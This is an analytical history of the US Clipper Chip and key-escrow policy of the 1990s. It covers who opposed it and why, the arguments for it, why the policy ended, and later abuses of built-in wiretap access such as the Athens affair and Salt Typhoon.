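Most of Clipper's opponents were already against it before Blaze published his attack. They objected to the government holding the keys, or to the terms on which it would hold them, so lengthening the checksum to counter his attack would not have changed their minds.

### How large the opposition was

In July 1993 the Commerce Department proposed the Escrowed Encryption Standard and received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. When the department adopted the standard the following February, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) acknowledged that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were against it. These comments were not all independent, however, as the EFF had collected 225 of the 298 by e-mail,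 and more than 80 per cent of the 298 repeated the EFF's own points. NIST also thought that many commenters had misunderstood, or did not believe, the promise that the standard would be voluntary.

Some criticism came from a federal advisory board on computer security. EPIC records that the board held several days of hearings and passed two critical resolutions in June 1993. One member called the notice proposing the standard "content-free" because it contained so little about how escrow would work.

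In January 1994 about 40 cryptographers, security specialists and privacy advocates asked President Clinton to withdraw the proposal. They included Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had devised the key exchange that AT&T's device used, and Philip Zimmermann, who wrote PGP. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) organised the letter, then invited the public to sign by e-mailing the words "I oppose Clipper" (*Electronic Petition to Oppose Clipper*, 1994). On 29 April it took more than 47,000 names to the White House. Nearly a thousand of them came from government and military sites, according to CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994). The total eventually passed 50,000. Everyone who signed was an internet user who had heard of the campaign, so the petition is good evidence of opinion among computer users but not among the wider public.

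The one poll of the wider public was by Yankelovich Partners, which questioned 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN (Time, 1994). Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of telephone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to wiretap, and 80 per cent opposed the Clipper Chip "when informed" about it. Time paraphrased the questions, and the second answer must have depended heavily on what the pollsters told people. They could accurately have described it as a chip that lets police with a warrant listen to drug dealers or as one that lets the government keep a key to people's telephones, and the two sound quite different. CPSR dropped the "when informed" qualification and announced that 80 per cent of the American public opposed Clipper. The poll supports a weaker claim, that most people put privacy first when asked to choose and that few liked the chip when told about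 it.

### Who the opponents were

The EFF did most of the lobbying. It coordinated a coalition of more than 50 computer companies, communications companies and public-interest groups, many of which also worried about selling the chip abroad. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the chip but did not sign the January letter.

The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and activists who argued on a shared mailing list, preferred to write and distribute encryption software that would make the policy irrelevant. They united against Clipper and held emergency meetings about it. John Gilmore, a founder of the group and an EFF board member, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the escrow agencies' entire database of keys. Releasing the keys would have let anyone decrypt Clipper calls, as the index to EFF's archive explains. NIST told a Senate subcommittee in June 1994 that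 the law allowed it to withhold them.

Some of the opposition came from outside the computing field. The Christian television programme *The 700 Club* warned viewers about the chip in October 1993, and the broadcaster Hugh Downs spoke against it on ABC radio the following March. In May 1994 Minnesota passed a law against using Clipper to encrypt medical records.

### The case for the chip

Clipper's defenders argued that the chip gave the police no new power to intercept anyone, because judges could already authorise wiretaps. It only ensured that agents could still understand the conversations they intercepted under a court order, which was the FBI's main concern. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel, defended the chip in "Don't Worry Be Happy", an essay in the June 1994 issue of *Wired*. He stressed the danger of private encryption without escrow and argued that escrow could serve both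 privacy and law enforcement. The NSA's director, McConnell (1994), described these two interests as only "seemingly" in conflict in his *Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Technology and the Law Subcommittee*.

Dorothy Denning gave the fullest defence. Her report from that February, *Encryption and Law Enforcement* (1994), drew partly on private conversations with FBI officials and mainly took their point of view. In May, in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation* (1994), she argued that the chip would also be good for its users, because Skipjack was stronger than DES, the chip would cost about $10 in large quantities, and the encryption would work without the owner doing anything.

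Denning also claimed that Clipper would protect people from illegal government wiretaps far better than anything they had. Most telephone calls in 1994 were not encrypted, so a corrupt agent needed only access to the line to listen. If the callers had Clipper telephones, he would also need both escrow agencies to release their halves of a key, and the system logged every step from the creation of a key to its deletion. Denning believed that an auditor could use these logs to detect any decryption outside the period of a court order.

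She accepted that encryption without escrow might spread anyway, but thought it would be irresponsible for the government to promote a standard that thwarted its own police when it had an alternative. She also argued that starting with escrow was safer. If it failed to protect users, the government could destroy the keys and leave everyone with strong encryption, whereas adding escrow after some other system had become common would be extremely difficult.

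The case for the chip was weakest in its evidence of harm. NIST acknowledged that police had encountered very little encryption by 1994, and CPSR read the FBI's own documents as showing that new telephone technology had not hampered wiretaps. The defence therefore rested on a forecast of harm. That objection is not fatal, because on Denning's account, waiting for evidence would have left it too late to act.

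### The next government

Jerry Berman, executive director of the EFF, objected before Congress that the safeguards depended on officials following rules the administration had written itself (Berman, 1994, *Testimony of Jerry J. Berman*). The administration had said it would not seek to put the escrow procedures into legislation or formal regulations, so a later administration could change them. The procedures also shielded the escrow agencies from liability for releasing a key wrongly or carelessly, whereas an ordinary escrow agent can expect to be held liable for such a mistake.

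The best-known version of the argument came two years later, in *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996). Zimmermann, who created PGP, was supporting a bill to relax export controls on encryption. He reminded the senators that the FBI had tapped Martin Luther King's telephone and had spied on the civil rights and anti-war movements under a programme called COINTELPRO. He said that a democracy sometimes elects very bad people but can normally remove them. A government that could watch everything its opponents did might prevent that, and "could very well be the last government we ever elect". He added that a communications network lasts for generations, while laws can change overnight. He therefore proposed that the government not be allowed to deploy any new technology that would strengthen a police state.

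Zimmermann's other evidence came from the FBI's separate campaign to make telephone networks easier to tap. In 1995 the bureau asked for the capacity to tap one per cent of all calls in major cities at once, at a time when American courts were authorising about a thousand wiretaps a year. Congress rejected the plan, but Zimmermann took the request as a sign of what the agency would do with the capability.

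Clipper was badly suited to surveillance on that scale. Jarvis and Martin point out that it was not meant for finding suspects, and investigators had to request a key for each chip. It would have suited the kind of abuse King suffered, in which officials choose their target first. A government that controlled both escrow agencies could also have combined their databases and obtained every key at once.

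Denning's reply about audits does not answer this objection. An audit can catch an agent who misuses a key, but it offers little protection against a government that appoints the auditors. Her comparison with unencrypted telephones is a better answer, because a hostile government could listen to those without any keys. The disagreement is about what people would have used without Clipper. If they would have kept making unencrypted calls, Clipper gave them slightly more protection from a bad government, but if they would have bought DES telephones or later used free software, it left them more exposed. The second comparison is better supported, because AT&T had already made a DES telephone and Zimmermann told the senators that any multimedia PC could now make secure calls with free software.

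There is a similar disagreement about which mistake would be easier to undo. Denning was right that the government could destroy the escrowed keys at any time, but a government that meant to abuse the keys would be the least likely to destroy them. Users also could not have confirmed that no copies survived.

### The secret cipher

Of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, 208 contained objections to the secrecy of Skipjack. Some commenters suspected a hidden weakness, and others said people would not rely on encryption that nobody outside the government could examine. NIST replied that the cipher had no trapdoors, that independent experts had reviewed it, and that escrow depended on keeping it secret.

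Berman found this suspicious. He asked why the government had gone to such lengths to make sure that users complied with escrow if the system was truly voluntary. Denning answered that people were free not to buy the chip, but the government did not want to give its own strong cipher to anyone who wished to avoid a wiretap. This answer is consistent, and it explains the secrecy without assuming a plan to make escrow compulsory.

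The suspicions about the cipher seem to have been wrong, but the objection to its secrecy was still sound, because buyers in 1994 had to take the word of both the agency that had the most to gain from a weakness and five reviewers the government had invited.

### Criminals and compulsion

Only 21 of the comments argued that criminals would not use the chip, but this objection challenged the scheme's purpose. Berman predicted that under a voluntary system "only the law-abiding would use the escrow system". The government would then have built an expensive way to wiretap the people it had least reason to monitor. NIST estimated that the system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. At the 1992 level of 919 wiretap orders, the running cost alone would be about $17,000 per order, even if every suspect used a Clipper telephone.

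The administration replied that escrow did not have to catch every criminal. It argued that if Clipper became cheap and common, many criminals would use it without much thought, as they used ordinary telephones, and even careful ones would have to talk to banks and suppliers who had it. This argument has some merit, since wiretaps had worked for decades although everyone knew that police could tap telephones. But NIST conceded in its answers to the Senate that if a suspect had already encrypted a message with DES, investigators could not discover this until they had obtained the escrowed key and decrypted the Clipper layer.

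The argument only worked if nearly everyone adopted the chip, which made people doubt that adoption would stay voluntary. Two hundred individuals and five industry organisations wanted guarantees that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST pointed to the administration's promise not to propose such a law. But the promise covered only that administration's intentions, so it was open to the same objection as the escrow rules.

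The signatories of the January letter thought that a ban might not be necessary, because the government was such a large customer that competing standards were unlikely to survive. Berman told Congress that the NSA planned to put between 10,000 and 70,000 Skipjack devices into a military messaging system, although the administration had promised to keep to 10,000 until it finished its policy review. Asked in June whether the government would drop Clipper if nobody else adopted it, NIST said that the standard should stay in force regardless.

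The more firmly the administration promised that the chip would be voluntary, the less it could claim that the chip would help with serious criminals. The FBI had privately recommended legislation for this reason, so the suspicion that NIST attributed to misunderstanding was right about the bureau. As far as the files show, it was wrong about the White House.

### What a better escrow system could have fixed

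Several objections applied only to Clipper. Berman suggested having more than two escrow agents, some of them outside the government, and making them strictly liable for unauthorised releases of keys. Congress could have written the rules into law. NIST said in June 1994 that a working group was already looking for escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. Denning described research on escrow in software and on a system by Silvio Micali of MIT that used public-key cryptography, in which each user has a published key and a matching secret one. A scheme of that kind did not need a secret cipher, although she admitted it was hard to stop users of escrow software from getting round the escrow.

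Another fault of this design was the permanent unit key, which the government defended. Critics wanted the agencies to release only the session key for each call, so that police could not decrypt anything outside the court order. Denning answered that a single investigation might involve hundreds of calls a day, and that so many requests would cripple the investigation. NIST also would not let owners change the unit key, because they might have replaced it with one that the government did not hold. These were real difficulties, but they do not show that the risk to the user was small.

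Other objections would have applied to any form of escrow. Criminals can avoid any voluntary system, whoever holds the keys. Even if private companies held the keys, a bad government could order them to hand the keys over, perhaps secretly. Jarvis and Martin note that the United States used covert legal orders to obtain user data from communications providers after the September 2001 attacks.

Berman added a constitutional argument. Police who search a home must normally announce themselves, and a wiretap is a rare exception. As people began to keep their papers on networks, he argued, access to escrowed keys without notice could turn the exception into a general power of secret search. The argument was weak against a chip for telephone calls, which police could already tap in secret, but much stronger against the versions planned for e-mail and files. It would also apply to any escrow system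 that did not tell people when their keys had been released.

In 1994 the EFF opposed the Clipper Chip's escrow scheme but was still asking for better escrow arrangements. By 2015 it was calling key escrow "key surrender" and rejecting it in every form.

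## Why did the government give up key escrow?

In 1996 the administration took up one of Berman's suggestions and offered to let private firms hold the keys. The White House set out the plan on 12 July in its *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996). Firms that users trusted would keep copies of users' keys, and some companies could keep their own. They would release a copy only to an owner who had lost the key or to police with legal authority. Users could choose any cipher and would not need a special chip. The White House called this key recovery and compared it to leaving a house key with a trusted neighbour.

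Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption (and was not the NSA director of the same surname), told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed key recovery as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys. This was a better argument for stored files than for conversations. A company needs to be able to read its encrypted records if an employee loses the key, but once a telephone call has ended, only someone who recorded it needs the key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) similarly reported that most parties to the dispute expected the market to produce key recovery for stored data, but that demand for it in communications was less certain.

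The July plan won little support from the computer industry or privacy advocates, according to a New York Times report summarised in an IEEE newsletter for security researchers.

### Exports in return for promises

On 1 October 1996 Gore made exporters a further offer. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys, up from 40 bits, if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery (White House, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). Each firm had to submit a plan and would receive a six-month licence. The government would renew the licence only if the firm met agreed milestones. The offer would last up to two years. After that, companies could no longer export 56-bit products without key recovery, while products with it could use keys of any length.

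The next day eleven companies, including Apple, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun and the encryption company RSA, formed what became the Key Recovery Alliance. It grew to more than fifty members, and Gore's office spoke of "a critical mass of companies willing to work with us".

The founders and the White House meant somewhat different things by key recovery. The founders' announcement, Business Wire's *High-Tech Leaders Join Forces to Enable International Strong Encryption* (1996), described a way to recover lost keys "without the need to store or 'escrow' them with a third party", whereas the July plan had third parties storing spare keys. IBM's representative stressed that businesses would control the recovery themselves.

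Some members were lukewarm. RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like "giving the government the keys to all of our personal and professional lives". He later told Jarvis and Martin that some companies had joined because they did not want to just say no, while others genuinely wanted to help. By March 1999 Apple had left. According to a Federal Register notice that month, Sun had earlier been listed as a member in error, although it was among the eleven founders named in 1996.

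### What ended when

Writers give dates from 1996 to 2000 for the end of key escrow, because the chip, the policy and the export rules ended at different times.

The EFF considers the Clipper proposal to have been dead by 1996. In Senate testimony that July, William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, listed Clipper among "previous efforts" and promised a smaller role for government (Reinsch, 1996, *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*).

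Jarvis and Martin date the end of the wider policy to late 1997. By then, McConnell recalled, the general feeling in government was that the horses were out of the barn and there was little point in holding back American industry. But the export rules still favoured key recovery for another year. The main changes were:

| Date | Exports allowed without an individual licence | Key recovery |
|---|---|---|
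| Before December 1996 | 40-bit keys | Not required |
| From December 1996 | 56-bit keys | Firm had to commit to building it |
| From December 1998 | 56-bit keys to almost any country; longer keys for banks, insurers, health care and online merchants in selected countries | Not required |
| From January 2000 | Any key length to almost any country, for non-government users | Not required |

Gore announced the third of these steps in September 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Loosen Encryption Restrictions* (1998) reported that the government would stop demanding a "spare key" in some products. The Commerce Department put the change into effect on 31 December, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

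By then there was little reason to control 56-bit encryption. In July 1996 the White House had argued that the computers used for all Social Security claims and payments would need years to decode one message encrypted with DES, which uses a 56-bit key. Two years later the EFF broke a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

The larger concession came in September 1999. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to businesses and individuals after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. The rules took effect in January 2000 and also let companies sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

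The government still wanted police to be able to read encrypted messages. Alongside the 1999 announcement, Clinton proposed a law that would have limited how officials could use keys they obtained under a court order. It would also have funded a technical centre at the FBI, as the administration was now trying to improve the bureau's own ability to deal with encryption.

### Flaws and free software

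Jarvis and Martin concluded from interviews with people who had taken part that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was most likely the deciding cause of the policy's failure. They approached 55 people between October 2020 and March 2021, and 11 agreed to speak. They interviewed them by video in early 2021 and asked everyone the same questions. The 11 included four former officials (two from the NSA and two from the White House and Commerce Department), two industry representatives, several privacy campaigners, and Denning.

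Some scholars have instead credited Blaze's 1994 attack. But the government went on promoting escrow for at least three years afterward, and key recovery did not use the LEAF that he had defeated. None of the interviewees called his attack decisive. Blaze claims only that it may have hastened Clipper's end. He thinks the policy would have failed anyway, partly because a growing database of users' keys would have been an attractive target for eavesdroppers.

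Jarvis and Martin also treat the NSA's trust in Blaze as evidence that his research did little damage. They write that the agency let him assess a Tessera prototype after reviewing his work, but he needed the card to do the research, so they have the order of events backwards. Their argument from the dates does not depend on this point.

A broader technical criticism may have mattered more. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who campaigned on the issue, said that a May 1997 paper by leading cryptographers on the risks of key recovery stopped the government from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us". The paper undercut officials' authority, but it gave them no reason to act until someone with more political influence used it.

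PGP seems to have worried officials less than its fame suggests. Baker said the NSA expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. He thought the agency would gladly have accepted a deal in which no company making more than $10 million a year wrote encryption. If he was right, the policy depended on the cooperation of the large firms that were lobbying against it.

### Code as speech

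Three lawsuits challenged the export rules. The plaintiffs argued that source code, the text a programmer writes, was speech protected by the First Amendment. They said that requiring a licence to publish it abroad was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein brought the most successful case. The government allowed exports of hash functions, which can reveal whether data has changed, but controlled exports of encryption. Bernstein wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into a cipher. He sued the State Department in 1995 with the EFF's support. Judge Patel in California ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and she later held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In November 1996, Clinton moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's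 rules, but Patel found those "even less friendly to speech" and struck them down too.

In March 1996, Phil Karn lost his lawsuit over exporting the diskette of code from Schneier's textbook. Judge Richey in Washington dismissed his constitutional claims as "meritless" and treated the export decision as a political question rather than one for a court. The Commerce Department refused him permission again in November 1997.

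Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued in August 1996 because his classes often included foreign students, and teaching them his simple encryption program might count as an export. Jarvis and Martin write that a judge granted him a preliminary injunction later that year, but the web address they cite for the order ends in "draft", so the order may be only a version his lawyers proposed. By January 2001, courts in California and Ohio had held that encryption source code was protected speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001).

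McConnell said the policy papers that went to the president and senior officials never mentioned these cases as relevant to key escrow, even though the Justice Department reviewed the papers. Denning and Schneier also doubted that the rulings had much effect, but Marc Rotenberg, who led EPIC, thought the rulings were influential.

The strongest dissent came from Richard George, a former technical director in the part of the NSA that protects information. He called the court rulings the "main driver" of the policy's end and said industry was not a big influence. He thought it mattered more that the country was "up in arms about the privacy issue" and the administration could see that escrow would not work against so much opposition. Jarvis and Martin question whether he was well placed to see the companies' lobbying. Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that he was wrong about the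 courts.

George's account fits the later events better than those of 1997. By then the government's only clear defeats had come from one trial judge, Patel, and it had persuaded a court to suspend her order during the appeal. In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld Patel's ruling against the Commerce Department's rules, and four months later the administration announced the end of most of the controls. Jarvis and Martin's study ends in late 1997, so it does not cover the appeals court's decision. The courts may have helped to end the export restrictions even if they had little to do with the loss of interest in key recovery.

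### Congress

In a 2003 article quoted by Jarvis and Martin, Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that if the White House had not withdrawn Clipper, Congress would have done so by passing the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. They also thought that foreign support might have persuaded Congress to accept the policy.

Congress was less united than this suggests. Members introduced bills to promote escrow and bills to abolish most controls, and none became law. When five House committees considered a later version of SAFE in 1999, the Armed Services and Intelligence committees rewrote it to be much more restrictive. Since Congress could not agree on a bill in 1999, it might not have passed one in 1997 either, though the administration could still have feared that it would. In a July 1996 statement, the White House gave "increasing Congressional interest" as one reason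 for needing a clear policy and opposed a bill to free exports.

### Foreign sales

American companies said they were already losing foreign sales because export rules kept their encryption weak, and that nobody abroad would buy products to which the US government had a key. Most of the evidence concerned only the first claim.

In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American firms generally could not export. Trusted Information Systems, a member of the Key Recovery Alliance, counted 656 foreign products in 1997, and a George Washington University study found more than 800 in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

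These counts show that foreign buyers could get encryption without buying American products. They do not show how much business American firms lost, because a product that sold ten copies counts the same as one that sold a million. They also do not show that American companies were falling behind, since the 1997 survey found 963 American products, about three for every two foreign ones.

Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's argument. He suggested that escrow might have sold abroad if, for example, Turkish authorities had held the keys to products sold in Turkey. He added that "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies", which he thought had probably doomed escrow.

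The NSA and the Commerce Department finished a joint market study in July 1995, after Baker had left the NSA. Reinsch described it to the Senate the following year. Staff at 31 embassies reported on local demand, and the NSA bought and analysed 28 foreign products. Officials also sent a questionnaire to about 200 American firms. Only 36 replied, so the officials concluded that many companies could not or would not put a figure on their losses.

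The study found that export controls had so far had a "minimal" effect on makers of general software such as word processors, because customers did not choose those products for their encryption. Companies that sold security software suffered more. Many could not sell a weak version abroad, and foreign customers tended to assume that any American product they could buy was unsatisfactory. In about half the countries surveyed, local sources believed the controls had reduced American firms' market share.

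Baker was therefore wrong that nobody examined the industry's losses, but right about the claim that mattered most for escrow. The study measured the effect of export limits on ordinary encryption, but not whether a German bank would buy an American product with key recovery if German authorities controlled access to the keys. Gore had proposed something close to Baker's Turkish example in October 1996, when he said access to keys abroad would follow the policies of the destination country. That proposal required other governments to build matching systems.

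Other governments mostly declined to support key escrow. In July 1996 the White House expected talks at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly wealthy countries, to produce principles that supported key recovery. France backed the American position, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil-liberties grounds. The principles the OECD published in 1997 did not endorse escrow. Britain had supported the United States at first, but its new Labour government backed away that year. In October 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, warning that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay in "the anonymous off-line world".

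American experts also advised the government to change course. In May 1996 the National Research Council, in a study requested by Congress, called escrow unproven. It advised the government to experiment with escrow but not promote it aggressively, and to relax export controls gradually. In 1998 a subcommittee advising the president on exports reported that business customers treated encryption as "a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker". It found that American software firms were pairing their products with foreign encryption, which benefited German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies. But the subcommittee's report is dated 18 September 1998, two days after Gore announced the relaxation, so it could have first persuaded him only if he knew its findings in advance.

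Industry's argument also appealed to officials who cared about surveillance. McConnell recalled the warning that the government would see less of what was going on if foreigners bought their encryption elsewhere. Reinsch said it was better for customers to buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one "that we didn't know anything about". Officials could therefore support freer exports on security grounds, though Reinsch remembered the FBI director as the person who never accepted the argument.

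### How far to trust the interviews

Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy laws may still restrict what former officials can say, and that both officials and campaigners may want to defend what they did. The interviewees were also recalling events from more than twenty years earlier. None was a former FBI official or Microsoft executive, although the FBI had pushed hardest for escrow and Microsoft, according to Baker, had led the lobbying against it. The interviewers asked about the influence of industry, private cryptographers and the court cases, but not directly about Congress or foreign governments. The fact that few interviewees brought up Congress is therefore weak evidence against Pednekar-Magal and Shields.

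The finding about industry is stronger than those limits suggest, because people who had been on opposite sides agreed on it. Denning, who had defended the chip, thought industry had played perhaps the largest role, and McConnell, who had run the policy, called it "the biggest factor". Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate what the companies achieved. Reinsch did not think there was a single cause, but he said everyone understood that the policy could not work if companies did not want to make the products.

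The privacy campaign still mattered. Foreign customers had a reason to avoid escrowed products only because they did not trust the US government with access to their messages, which was the campaigners' point. Baker thought privacy groups could not have won alone, but that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". His account is the most convincing of the eleven because the companies had the influence to change the policy, and distrust of the government gave them a believable argument.

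### The cost to the police

About a decade after the export rules changed, Blaze checked the FBI's fears against the government's annual wiretap report. In 2010 police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never prevented them from getting the evidence.

His explanation was that encryption protects messages in transit between devices, but the devices themselves hold readable copies or the keys. Investigators can go after a particular suspect's computer, while encryption still makes it hard to intercept everyone's messages at once. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock a terrorist's iPhone. It dropped the effort after reportedly getting into the phone with a third party's help.

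The wiretap count understates how much encryption hinders investigations. As the FBI has told Congress, investigators who expect encryption to defeat a wiretap may never apply for one, so those cases don't appear in the figures. The count also excludes locked phones that police have seized, and it dates from before most people used messaging apps that encrypt by default. By 2019 American investigators were encountering encryption in several hundred wiretaps a year, and in most of those they could not read the messages. The FBI's prediction looks more accurate now than it did in 2010, although an investigation can still succeed when a wiretap fails.

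Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups. That February Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users.

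## Have other systems with built-in access been abused?

Clipper never came into wide use, so there is no record of whether thieves would have stolen the escrowed keys or officials would have misused them. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) made the fullest case that such theft or misuse would happen, in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The eleven cryptographers and security specialists included Blaze, as well as Whitfield Diffie and John Gilmore, who had both opposed the chip. They ignored the differences between designs and started from what the police wanted from all of them, which was access without the user's knowledge, to live calls as well as stored files, within two hours and at any time of day. Any system that did this would need a very sensitive secret that was always available.

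Ordinary encrypting telephones can destroy the session key when a call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording of the call. Escrow removes this protection, called forward secrecy, because someone must keep the means of recovering the key. A recovery agent would also hold many customers' keys in one place, which would justify thieves spending much more on an attack than they would to steal any single customer's key.

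The deadline makes the secret harder to guard. For each request, a recovery agent would have to identify the officer, check the court order, find the right key, send it securely and record what it had done. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. The agent might not have time to investigate a suspicious request, and a thief who stole an officer's signature key could forge requests for other people's keys. Splitting keys between agents, as Clipper did, would reduce the risk, but it would cost more and the agents would still have to reassemble each key quickly.

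Abelson and colleagues also argued that access features make a system so complicated that it probably contains flaws that let outsiders read data. Their example, Clipper, does not quite fit, because neither Blaze's attack nor Frankel and Yung's let outsiders listen to calls. Blaze's let users escape escrow, and Frankel and Yung's let a criminal borrow an honest user's LEAF. The flaws do show that even the NSA found such a system hard to build.

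All eleven reconvened in 2015, with four new colleagues, after the FBI director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted services. Comey said he wanted a "front door" governed by clear law, and argued that designing access in from the start was safer than improvising it later. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, replied that the risks had grown since 1997. Companies were adopting forward secrecy, which escrow would force them to abandon. Many now used a single key both to hide a message and to prove who had sent it, so anyone who obtained that key could forge messages as well as read them. By then the group could also cite real breaches, which they described as a "small but troubling number of cases".

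### The Athens wiretaps

The best-documented case took place in Greece. The software that runs a modern telephone exchange usually includes a function for lawful wiretaps. An employee who receives a warrant enters the phone number in a management program, and the exchange sends the police a copy of each call.

Vodafone Greece used Ericsson exchanges, in which the function that copied calls was separate from the program that managed the taps. According to *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007), an upgrade in 2003 installed the copying function even though Vodafone had not bought the management program. Vodafone could therefore tap its customers' calls but lacked the tool that normally recorded which taps were authorised.

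In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders loaded about 6,500 lines of their own code into three of the exchanges. The code started the copying function directly and sent a duplicate of each call to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It also hid itself from the commands technicians used to list running programs. If the intruders typed six spaces after an innocuous command, the exchange stopped logging what they did.

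The intruders tapped about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The tapping came to light by accident, after the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and the update stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the rogue code and the list of numbers.

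Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed on 8 March, before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. The company later lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books under its normal schedule. A Greek regulator fined it €76 million. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote, nobody knew who the intruders were. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former US embassy official whom the press linked to the CIA, but that is only an accusation.

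Abelson and colleagues cite the affair as ten months of spying on 100 senior members of the government. The chronology in *The Athens Affair* gives about seven months, and many of the targets were outside the government. The affair still supports their main point, because the wiretap function provided much of what the intruders needed. It is less clear whether the intruders would have failed without that function. They were skilled enough to rewrite the exchange's software while it was running, and calls passed through the exchange unencrypted, so they might have written a copying function themselves.

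According to Spinellis's blog, two of the 1997 group drew slightly different lessons from the Athens affair. Blaze saw it as evidence that wiretap interfaces invite abuse, while Steve Bellovin put more emphasis on logging and procedure. Better logging would have helped the investigators. But Denning had defended Clipper partly by arguing that auditors could detect misuse from its records, and the Athens intruders had turned off the logging.

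Employees can abuse wiretap systems too. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges, journalists and business leaders. Abelson and colleagues thought the motive was money, possibly through blackmail. They also report that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch submitted to it for testing that was built to comply with wiretap mandates.

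### Why Congress passed a wiretap law

In October 1994, eight months after adopting the Clipper standard, the United States passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required telephone companies to be able to isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to police who had a court order. An earlier version proposed by the FBI had failed to find a sponsor in 1992.

Under CALEA, a telephone company had to decrypt a call only if it had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. Customers could use any encryption they liked, and the law did not require anyone to deposit a key. It also exempted "information services", which then covered most of the internet.

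These limits probably explain much of why the two proposals fared differently. Clipper depended on people choosing to buy a special product, while CALEA applied to every telephone company, so none gained an advantage by refusing. The companies had already tapped lines for the police for decades, and they sold a domestic service, so they had no foreign buyers to lose. Congress also authorised $500 million to help them modify existing equipment.

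The bill also divided the people who had united against Clipper. The EFF helped negotiate privacy limits on it, which angered some of the group's supporters. As one safeguard, the final law required a telephone company employee to take part in activating any tap on the company's premises, so that the police could not switch one on remotely.

CALEA preserved a power the police already had, whereas Clipper would have extended that power to calls that encryption would otherwise have protected. That made CALEA easier to defend, but it left open how widely the law's requirements would apply. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied them to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

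### Salt Typhoon

In the autumn of 2024 the press reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials attribute the group, known as Salt Typhoon, to Chinese intelligence. It compromised AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, among others, and recorded calls by "very senior" American political figures, according to Anne Neuberger, a White House security official quoted in ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. The FBI said in 2025 that the group had hit organisations in more than 80 countries.

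In the main official statement about the wiretap data, on 13 November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

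The hackers therefore obtained material connected with lawful surveillance. The statement does not say whether they took it from the wiretap systems themselves, or whether they used those systems to listen to calls. Some later accounts go further. TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised* (March 2026) says the group compromised federal government systems used for wiretap requests, but the official statement described breaches of the companies' networks.

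CALEA is also only one possible explanation for the breach. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the government had been warned four years earlier that weak security in the national telephone networks had created a "perilous" situation. Hackers exploiting those weaknesses could have stolen call records even if the law had not required a wiretap function. But surveillance records are especially useful to a spy service because they can reveal which of its agents the police are watching. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote that Chinese hackers had earlier broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably for counter-intelligence.

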